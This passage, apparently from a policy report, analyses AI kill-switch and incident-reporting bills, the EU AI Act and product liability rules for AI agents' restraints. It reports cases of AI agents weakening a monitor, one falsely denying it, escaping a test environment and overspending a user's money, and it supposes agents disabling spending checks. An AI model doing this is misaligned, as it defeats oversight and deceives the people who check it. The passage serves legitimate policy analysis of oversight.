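| What enforcement changed | Better targeting where officers have readers | More revocations, then stricter vetting | More than 70 cases; no measured fall in tampering | Perhaps less tampering, but the surveys aren't comparable |

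### What transfers to operators of AI agents

The findings about motive transfer best, because they concern people under pressure to get work done. A purchasing manager waiting for a blocked order is in much the same position as a machinist who can't see his work. Before a company installs a restraint, the restraint's designers should list the jobs that would tempt staff to switch it off, such as adding a supplier or buying an urgent part, and provide a safe way to do each one. The percentages don't transfer, because they depend on how often a particular device gets in the way and how easily people can defeat it.

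Logging-device vendors, engine makers and machine fitters have all helped customers avoid a rule or broken it themselves, and a restraint vendor would also have customers who wanted fewer blocked orders. A law on AI agents could follow the Clean Air Act and prohibit supplying a bypass as well as using one. Relying on the vendor's own certificate would also be risky, although the American experience doesn't show how much better independent testing would be.

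Other comparisons rest only on analogy. An officer can see a lorry that sends no signal, but an unregistered agent can run on a server without passing any checkpoint. The EPA could count altered trucks because sellers kept records and locked each tune to a vehicle. A free program for disabling an agent's restraint would leave no sales to trace, and one operator could use it on a thousand agents at once. Pursuing sellers might therefore achieve less with agents than with trucks.

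None of these regimes offers evidence about a machine that tampers with its own restraint, so they don't show whether an agent, like a machinist, will leave a restraint alone if it has a permitted way to finish the job. OpenAI's coding agents weakened a monitor while doing ordinary work, but that doesn't show that they would have left a more convenient one alone. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same task under restraints that differ only in how much they obstruct it.

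## What AI law requires and proposes

By December 2026, legislators in the United States and the European Union had written rules that resemble parts of the duty. Most require a company to be able to stop an AI system, or to tell a public authority when something serious goes wrong.

| Law or bill | Restraint | Tampering by the agent | Tampering by people | Outside report | Who it covers | Status in December 2026 |
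|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ability to stop the system | Concealment, or subversion as part of a loss of control | Only interference with a shutdown instruction | Homeland Security, within 15 days | Companies offering AI that cost over $100 million in computing and earned at least $500 million | In House committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | None | Any attempt to get round safeguards | Mainly theft of a model | Commerce, within 7 days | Developers that the department designates | Sent to House committee in June |
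| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | None; developers write their own risk plans | Deception that subverts controls and raises catastrophic risk | Unauthorised access or changes to a model | Commerce | Developers of the largest models | In House committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| California's SB 53 | None; developers write their own risk plans | Much as in the FRONTIER Act | Unauthorised access or changes that injure someone | State, within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Developers of the largest models | In force |
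| New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | None | Essentially as in California | Essentially as in California | State, within 72 hours | Developers of the largest models | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Ability to stop the system | Only if serious harm follows | Only if serious harm follows | National authority, within 15 days or sooner | Providers, with some duties on operators | Most duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
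| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None specified | Only if serious harm follows, though lawyers dispute this | Only if serious harm follows | AI Office, without undue delay | Developers of the most powerful models | In force |

None of these measures imposes the full duty. They don't require an always-on restraint that checks each action, and they don't specify whether the operator or the vendor pays when a restraint malfunctions. China, South Korea and Singapore have their own AI rules, which might impose a fuller duty. The American measures apply only to companies that develop powerful AI systems or offer them to others, so a company that only uses an AI agent to make purchases would have no duties under them.

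### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026. Lieu's draft of 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write the rules. Companies would then have to maintain the ability to stop a system from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or shut the whole system down.

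Suspending one account is the most precise of these powers, and the department could itself identify an account as risky. But this power, like any kill switch, has no effect until someone uses it.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its work to a backup. These resemble the fallbacks that a hospital or power station would need. However, the department could choose not to require them, and they would apply only when there was evidence of a credible risk, so they would not check every action.

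#### Which tampering would count

A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The draft recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
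- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The draft's examples of losing control include a system that subverts a monitor, changes its safety restrictions without authorisation or gains access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An agent that raised its own spending limit would seem to fit. But the definition begins with an unintended goal, and a purchasing agent that removes the approval step so that a laptop arrives sooner is pursuing the goal the company gave it, by a forbidden method. A court might hold that subverting a monitor is enough, since the draft lists it as an example, or that the agent must also have been pursuing an unintended goal.

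The same question would arise for OpenAI's coding agents, which weakened the company's monitoring in October while doing assigned work. The concealment clause applies whatever the system's goal, but an agent that switches off a monitor with a command visible in the log may not have concealed anything. Congress could remove the doubt by making subversion of a monitor a covered incident regardless of the goal.

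The draft covers much less of the tampering done by people. Only the first kind of incident clearly includes it, and only when there is a shutdown instruction to obstruct. An engineer who blocked a shutdown would trigger a report, but a manager who gave the agent a second login to avoid the spending check would not. A vendor that disabled the stop mechanism when nobody was trying to use it apparently wouldn't trigger one either. The vendor would be breaching its duty to maintain the mechanism, but the draft doesn't list that breach among the incidents a company must report.

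An incident also has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether this would exclude a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exclusion arguably ended when the agents got out. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the test was still under way.

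The exclusion was almost certainly not a response to that case. Lieu's draft is dated 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), which cites the incident as evidence that companies need stronger duties to share information.

The version of the bill introduced on 23 July has the same thresholds, penalties and deadlines as the draft, according to PRIA's bill tracker summary, *AI Kill Switch Act*. The summary describes covered incidents only in terms of deaths and economic damage, so it doesn't show whether the wording on subverting a monitor changed.

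#### Thresholds, penalties and the 30-day allowance

The bill would apply to a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company would also have to be offering the system to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Because a new system has no earnings from the previous year, on a literal reading its developer might not have to maintain a stop mechanism until the following January, although the department could change the definition by rule.

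Once the department determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order a company to act. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and technical records, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance through an audit, an inspection or the technical records. Keeping the weights and records would preserve evidence of how an agent had got past a monitor, which a shutdown alone might destroy.

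A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At $2 million a day, a company that had earned just enough to fall under the bill would owe a year's revenue from the system after 250 days. The department would have to consider whether a company had disclosed the violation voluntarily, which would give companies some reason to report violations themselves.

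The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Some allowance is sensible, because all software has defects and a company shouldn't be fined for every crash. But a company that rarely tests its stop mechanism might never discover a defect, and then the 30 days would never start. The allowance also doesn't require the company to pause the system during the repair, and an agent taking two actions a second would complete about 5.2 million in 30 days.

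A duty to keep restraints always on would need a much shorter allowance, based on what the agent can do while unrestrained. Lieu's allowance also affects only whether the government can fine the company, not who compensates a customer for the defect.

### Reporting attempts, not only harm

Moran's own bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), comes closer to requiring reports of tampering. It would give a developer seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about behaviour showing that a model was attempting to circumvent safeguards, evade human oversight or resist shutdown. Developers would have to report failed attempts too, and nobody would have to prove that the model had an unintended goal.

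Read literally, the bill's wording might cover every case in which an agent asks to change its own settings and is refused. That could produce a flood of trivial reports, as has happened with ankle monitors. The bill requires the department to minimise ambiguity and undue burden, so the department could set a reporting threshold in its rules. It would also have to require faster reports of anything that posed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

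The exception for testing is narrower than Lieu's. A developer could leave out behaviour that arose solely from a test designed to provoke it, but only if the model was not in production use and the behaviour did not indicate what the model would do in production. OpenAI presumably didn't design its test to provoke an escape from its own controls, so it would probably have had to report the Hugging Face incident.

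Developers would also have to report some near misses, such as an AI agent's attack on a power company that would have caused serious damage if the company had not happened to fix the flaw that morning. These reports would usefully supplement tampering reports, because a restraint may let an attack through without producing a tampering alert, and that failure is worth knowing about even if the attack does no damage.

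The bill's main weakness is its reliance on developers. If an agent at the purchasing company disabled the restraint, the company and the restraint's vendor might know, but the developer that trained the model probably wouldn't, and its duty begins only when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something has happened. The bill also covers little tampering by people, apart from theft or attempted theft of a model's weights.

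The bill protects developers that report promptly. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit. Government agencies could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty, but they could use it to deal with a danger. The developer would remain liable for the underlying incident if someone could prove it from other evidence. Ordinary logs should count as other evidence, because the developer creates them whether or not it has anything to report.

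This protection would make it less risky for a developer to report frankly, but it is broad. If a developer reported that its own staff had repeatedly switched off a safeguard, Commerce could respond to the danger, but it could punish the staff's conduct only if it found the same facts independently.

### The FRONTIER Act and approved auditors

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also on 23 July. It would apply to developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary at the Department of Commerce. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day.

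Under one clause, a model's tampering counts as a critical safety incident if the model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. The deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The bill's threshold for catastrophic risk is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's October case involved some deception, because one agent wrongly denied weakening the monitor. But it would be hard to show that a routine coding job had raised the risk of a disaster on that scale.

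Another clause covers loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt. The definitions don't cover what counts as losing control, so a regulator could read the clause broadly and apply it to cases that don't meet the deception test.

The larger developers would also have to pay for outside checks:

| Developer, with its affiliates, over 36 months | Outside check |
|---|---|
| More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own published risk plan |
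| More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also an ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A developer could pass a yearly compliance audit by following a weak plan. The licensed verifier would have to go further and judge whether the plan and the developer's monitoring reduce catastrophic risk enough.

Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other, although the developer would pay for the audit. The bill would also, unusually, require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to find faults, but it might also encourage them to make long lists of minor recommendations to protect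 their licences.

American lorry regulators had trouble after they let vendors of logging devices certify their own products. Using the verifiers would avoid self-certification, but the verifiers would assess how a laboratory manages catastrophic risk. To approve restraints for ordinary agents, they would need to test particular products, for example by trying to get an EUR 8,000 order past the check.

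The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. Lieu's bill would allow an emergency order only after a covered incident had occurred. An agent's attempt to subvert a monitor might count as such an incident even if it did no damage, so the two bills may differ less than they seem to.

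### Progress in Congress

According to Fischer and Presta, no federal law clearly requires American companies to report that an AI agent has broken out of its test environment. None of the three bills had become law by the start of December 2026.

Lieu's bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. It had gained 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans. Lieu says Congress could pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it, but its prospects may then be better because his party won control of both chambers and House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post in November.

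Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June without a cosponsor, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Moran will also co-chair a new cross-party group on AI safety. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the group plans to help write AI bills and advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

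Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act went to the same committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would require companies to report more kinds of incident and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

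The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits and risk transparency. Trahan's outline of 19 November would override only the weaker state laws, though she had not yet released the text, according to Broadband Breakfast. Under the bill as introduced, a state probably could not require AI laboratories to report tampering. It might still be able to require a company that buys an AI agent to keep a restraint running, because that company is not a developer.

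### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those used in listed fields such as hiring, and some safety components of infrastructure or regulated products. An agent that helps run a power station might count as high-risk, but an ordinary purchasing agent probably wouldn't.

Several articles contain pieces of the duty:

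| Article | Requirement for high-risk systems | What the duty would add |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system can record events automatically | A tamper-evident log, with its latest code held outside the company |
| 14, human oversight | People can monitor the system and interrupt it, for example with a stop button | A check on every action, whether or not anyone is watching |
| 15, robustness and security | The system resists outsiders' attempts to alter it | Protection against the agent, the operator and the vendor as well |
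| 26, operators' duties | The operator follows the instructions, assigns trained people to oversee the system, monitors it and keeps logs for at least six months | A duty to keep a restraint running |
| 73, incident reports | The provider reports serious incidents | Reports of tampering that has done no harm |

These duties were to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

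Of the measures in the table, Article 26 comes closest to regulating the operator of an agent. A power company would have to monitor its agent, suspend it if it became dangerous, and tell the provider and the authorities about any serious incident. However, Article 26 would not require an incident report if a shift manager disabled the agent's restraint overnight and restored it in the morning with no harm done.

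The reason is the Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. An incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A false stop that cut off a hospital's ventilation and injured a patient could therefore be reportable even though nobody had tampered with anything, while a failed attempt to disable the ventilation agent's restraint would not be. The proposed duty would require a report of the attempt and leave the false stop to the liability rule. An authority would learn more from both kinds of report than from either alone.

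The definition is also open to dispute. DLA Piper notes that the Act defines many of its terms vaguely or not at all, and that industry has criticized this. A purchasing company that lost EUR 8,000 could not easily tell whether the loss counted as serious harm to property.

Providers normally have up to 15 days to report an incident, but only ten for a death and two for serious disruption of infrastructure. The period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, but the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm or reasonably could have. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later, much like an automatic notice followed by a written account. The provider must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into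 the cause. This rule would help in a tampering case, where a hasty repair could erase the evidence of who changed what.

Failing to report can bring a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

### General-purpose models and the Hugging Face inquiry

The AI Act's other reporting duty, in Article 55, already applies. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. The European Commission has published a template for these reports and says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Freshfields explains that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems doesn't apply to this duty, so developers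 can't simply rely on its examples.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in was a serious incident. Nobody died and the attack didn't disrupt critical infrastructure, so Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. They add that the Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but isn't binding.

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta link to the same article to support their doubts about the definition, so the two accounts may be closer than their conclusions suggest. Herbosch, Fischer and Presta all expect the Act to miss some break-ins.

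OpenAI reported the incident, and the AI Office's investigation could show how much detail the office expects in a developer's report. The office may first have to decide whether OpenAI was required to report, because a company that reported voluntarily would have a reasonable defence against a penalty for leaving something out.

A ruling in the AI Office's favour would help with break-ins but might not help with tampering. If one of OpenAI's agents switched off a monitor and then turned it back on, having done nothing else, it would not have breached anyone's computer system or caused any of the kinds of harm the Act lists. The AI Office would strongly want to know that a powerful model had done this, but the developer could plausibly conclude that it had nothing to report.

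### The state laws

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The laws in New York and Illinois set the ordinary deadline at 72 hours but define such incidents in essentially the same way, according to Fischer and Presta.

That definition closely resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act, including its clause about a model that deceives its developer. California's version is narrower in one important way, because it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the known break-outs clearly met this test. A 72-hour deadline is therefore of little use in such cases, because it may never start.

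California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Under the provisions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description in plain language and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a supplier that received a strange order could in principle alert the state without waiting for the developer. But reports don't have to include logs or a code that fixes their contents. Without these, an investigator would have trouble showing that a company had later changed its records.

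Developers must also send California confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Internal use matters here because OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring during internal work, where no customer could have noticed. Such a summary might mention a general weakness in monitoring, but it would be a poor substitute for a report of each attempt to weaken it.

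### Guidance for operators, and a voluntary accord

The Stop Rogue AI Act, an American bill, concerns organisations that use agents. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for finding agents, verifying their builders and monitoring what they do. The bill also calls for tamper-proof logs of agents' actions. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office argues in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that most organisations can't reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems, who built them or what they can reach.

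A purchasing company that followed such guidelines would be more likely to notice an agent with a second login. But this institute's guidelines are normally voluntary, so a manager could ignore them unless another law or a contract required compliance. Gottheimer announced the bill as introduced on 9 September, but a week later WLRN still listed it among bills awaiting formal introduction.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary as well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026 and committed to four layers of controls and audits. These could help a company discover that its agents had been weakening a monitor, but the accord gives no regulator the power to fine a company for failing to disclose such a discovery.

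Some groups want Congress to go further. Lau and colleagues describe a roadmap in which the Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, calls for mandatory incident reports, a government power to halt dangerous models and rules on AI liability. The pending bills deal mainly with incident reports and the power to halt models. Their penalties would go to the government, not to a supplier or purchasing company that lost money. The federal computer-crime law is also a poor fit, because it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta note that this is hard to prove when an AI system acts by itself. The injured company would have to rely on its contracts and on general liability law.

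## Who pays when the restraint malfunctions

If a restraint fails to stop an agent when it should, the harm usually falls on someone outside the company, whereas a needless stop usually costs the operator money because its work doesn't get done. The AI laws and bills don't settle who pays in either case, so victims have to rely on contract, negligence and product liability law, which courts and legislators developed for other kinds of accident.

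### Two failures at the purchasing company

Suppose the company keeps a supplier off its approved list because the supplier's electric heaters have no safety certificate. The restraint fails, and the agent buys one of the heaters for the reception area. The heater catches fire and burns a visitor. A month later, the restraint blocks an order for a machine part because an approved supplier has changed its name. The production line stands idle for a day, which costs the company EUR 30,000.

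A false stop could injure people other than the agent's user, such as patients if it cut off a hospital's ventilation, and a missed stop can cost the user money. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a *New York Times* story about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly EUR 4,000 to attend. A working spending limit would have blocked the deal.

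| | Missed stop: the visitor's burns | False stop: the idle production line |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The visitor has no contract with the vendor | The company can claim from the vendor, up to any cap |
| Negligence | The visitor can sue the company or the vendor, but must prove carelessness | Courts rarely award purely financial losses |
| Product liability | The visitor can sue the vendor without proving carelessness | No claim under EU rules |

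The company's best chance of recovering the EUR 30,000 is its contract with the vendor. But software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees, and exclude lost production. If the restraint costs EUR 12,000 a year, the company might get EUR 12,000, or nothing if the exclusion covers its loss.

In negligence, the visitor would have to prove that someone's carelessness caused the burns. The company may have been careless if it ignored a missing heartbeat, and the vendor if it released an update without testing it. Yao points out that neither the user nor the developer can usually predict the steps an agent will take, which makes it hard to show that the harm was foreseeable. Some scholars answer that courts need only ask whether that general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but says it doesn't settle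 how to divide the fault among several parties. Foreseeability should be less of an obstacle with a restraint, because a vendor that sells a check on orders can foresee that a bad order will get through when the check fails.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Product liability would give the visitor a better claim. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if they took every reasonable care. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

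Under European Union product liability law, software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it. One example in the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, is the smoke alarm, and a restraint that keeps out unsafe heaters seems similar. Under the recitals, a product may also be defective if it relies on an internet connection and doesn't stay safe when the connection fails. A vendor whose restraint let every order through during an outage would therefore be taking a legal risk.

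#### Updates and evidence

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence isn't available if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If the restraint worked in January and a March update broke it, the manufacturer is still liable. But it isn't liable for a missing security fix if it supplied the fix and the company never installed it.

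The visitor still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the restraint was defective if the vendor doesn't disclose it, if the restraint didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

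According to the recitals, a product also counts as breaking a mandatory rule if it lacks a legally required way to log its operation. A law requiring tamper-evident logs would therefore help the visitor even if it didn't mention liability.

Making the restraint compulsory could also help the vendor, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that results from complying with the law. Suppose a regulation required every agent to stop within 30 seconds of losing its restraint, and a ventilation agent injured a patient by stopping. The vendor could argue that the regulation had caused the defect. A legislature that requires agents to stop when they lose their restraints should therefore decide who compensates people injured by those stops.

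#### Tampering, modification and business losses

If an outside attacker exploits a flaw in the restraint, the vendor owes the visitor the same amount as it would without the attack. The same is true if a manager at the purchasing company contributed to the accident by tampering, although the vendor may recover some of the money from the company under national law. If the restraint was sound until the manager disabled it, the vendor could deny that it was defective. The visitor might reply that a safe design should have resisted such an obvious form of tampering, since courts consider foreseeable misuse.

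The directive usually doesn't apply to the operator, but the operator counts as a manufacturer if it builds a restraint for its own use, or if it substantially modifies the vendor's restraint without the vendor's consent and puts it back into service. Adding a supplier to the approved list presumably wouldn't be a substantial modification, but rewriting the code that checks the list might be. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a vendor that builds such software into its own product is liable for the defects.

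Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The visitor could claim for the burns and a ruined coat, but a sole trader couldn't claim for a van used only for work. Purely financial losses don't count, so the company can't claim for the idle production line or the EUR 8,000 order to an unapproved supplier. Most false stops fall outside the directive for the same reason.

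The agent's vendor can't use a contract to limit what it owes the visitor. But if a small software firm supplies the restraint as a component, the vendor and the firm can agree that the vendor won't recover its losses from the firm. This protects small firms from ruin but gives them less reason to improve the restraint.

#### National law

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by September, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026). In November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia, but Lanphear and colleagues give the date and number of the Lithuanian act, so their count is probably right. Germany published its act on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability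 Directive* (2026), although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline. Until a country writes the directive into its law, an injured person there generally can't rely on it in a claim against a private company.

National laws also differ. Under the directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland doesn't allow this defence. Finland and Sweden have proposed dropping "excessive" from the test for difficulties of proof, which would help claimants. Lanphear and colleagues, who write for defence lawyers, question whether the directive permits that change.

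A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will be able to order third parties to disclose evidence, including suppliers, software providers and the authorities that supervise products. The visitor's lawyers might therefore be able to get the company's logs or the tampering reports held by the outside body. A third party can withhold its trade secrets, and if it refuses to disclose something, the court won't presume that the restraint was defective.

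The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament's centrist parties disagreed in October 2026 over whether to bring it back. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. But the AI Act's fines don't compensate victims, so they wouldn't pay for the visitor's treatment.

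Britain may follow the EU's approach. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes a Law Commission proposal to treat software and AI systems as products, with a final report expected in late 2027.

### American law

In California, neither company can defend itself by arguing that the AI system caused the harm autonomously. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through AB 316, has barred that defense since 1 January 2026 for any defendant that developed, modified or used the system. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

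If the heater burned a visitor in California, the purchasing company couldn't escape liability under AB 316 by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that the fire was unforeseeable or that the restraint's vendor was at fault. Both companies could therefore be held liable, and AB 316 doesn't specify how much each should pay.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further by creating a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Companies that deploy a system would face these claims mainly if they substantially modified it or intentionally misused it. A company that bought an agent and ran it as supplied would probably not be liable, even if it had neglected its approved list. Like the other federal bills, the act is still pending.

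### What each rule would lead the parties to do

Liability rules also affect how much care companies take before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a restraint has a 2% chance each year of failing to stop an agent, and that failure would cause EUR 1,000,000 of harm to outsiders. The vendor can lower that chance by testing its updates more thoroughly, and the operator can lower it by keeping its list current and sending regular test orders.

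| Who takes care | Yearly cost of care | Chance of failure | Average yearly harm | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 2% | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Vendor | 5,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Operator | 3,000 | 1.5% | 15,000 | 18,000 |
| Both | 8,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 13,000 |

The total cost is lowest when both companies take care. But each considers only its own costs, so the result depends on who has to pay for the harm. The next table assumes that courts have perfect information and that both companies can pay and make no side deals.

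| Liability rule | Does the vendor take care? | Does the operator take care? | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pays | No | No | 20,000 |
| Vendor pays everything | Yes | No | 15,000 |
| Operator pays everything | No | Yes | 18,000 |
| Each pays half | It makes no difference to the vendor | No | 15,000 or 20,000 |
| Operator pays if it was careless; otherwise the vendor pays | Yes | Yes | 13,000 |

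No fixed split of the bill between the vendor and the operator makes both take care. The vendor's care costs EUR 5,000 and reduces the average harm by EUR 10,000, so it saves the vendor money only if the vendor pays for more than 50% of the harm. The operator's care costs EUR 3,000 and reduces the average harm by EUR 5,000, so the operator would have to pay for more than 60%, and the two shares would add up to more than 100%.

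The last rule in the table avoids this problem. The operator can spend EUR 3,000 to avoid an average bill of at least EUR 10,000, so it takes care. The vendor then pays for any failure that remains. On average, the vendor would pay EUR 15,000 a year if it took no care and EUR 10,000 if it did, including the cost of the care.

Ordinary negligence law would also make both parties take care, if courts set the standard correctly. But when the restraint failed despite everyone's care, the visitor would get no compensation. Those failures cause an average of EUR 5,000 of harm a year.

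These figures leave out false stops. Suppose a stricter setting would prevent another EUR 2,000 of harm from missed stops each year but cause EUR 10,000 of harm from false stops. A vendor that paid only for missed stops would be tempted to choose it. Competition would limit this because customers could switch vendors, but they would have less choice if the restraint were compulsory and few vendors were approved. The vendor should bear some of the cost of false stops too, perhaps by paying a refund for each hour of wrongly blocked work.

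#### Contracts

A contract can correct a poor liability rule. If the law makes the operator pay for all the harm, the operator can offer the vendor EUR 6,000 a year for better testing. The vendor makes a profit of EUR 1,000, the operator's average bill for harm falls by EUR 10,000, and the total cost drops from EUR 18,000 to EUR 13,000. If the vendor pays for all the harm, it can offer a discount to operators that take care, but the two companies together gain only EUR 2,000. They won't make the deal if negotiating the discount and checking that the operator has earned it cost more than that. A small shop that has to accept the vendor's standard terms probably can't negotiate at all.

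Contracts can also make the result worse. If the operator pays the visitor and, under the contract, can recover at most EUR 100,000 from the vendor, better testing saves the vendor only EUR 1,000 a year (1% of the cap) but costs it EUR 5,000.

#### Insolvency and missing evidence

A vendor can't pay more than it has. If it has EUR 300,000 and would go bankrupt if it owed more, better testing reduces its average bill by only EUR 3,000 a year. The vendor would need at least EUR 500,000 for the testing to cover its cost. With less than that, it skips the testing, so even the rule that made both companies take care fails, and the yearly total goes back up to EUR 18,000. The visitor may also go unpaid.

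Missing evidence has a similar effect. If victims can prove their case only four times in ten, testing saves the vendor an average of EUR 4,000 in payments, again less than the testing costs. Smaller problems can also add up. A vendor that has EUR 800,000 and expects to lose 60% of cases would save 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.6 = EUR 4,800, slightly less than the cost of testing.

### CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and interlock vendors

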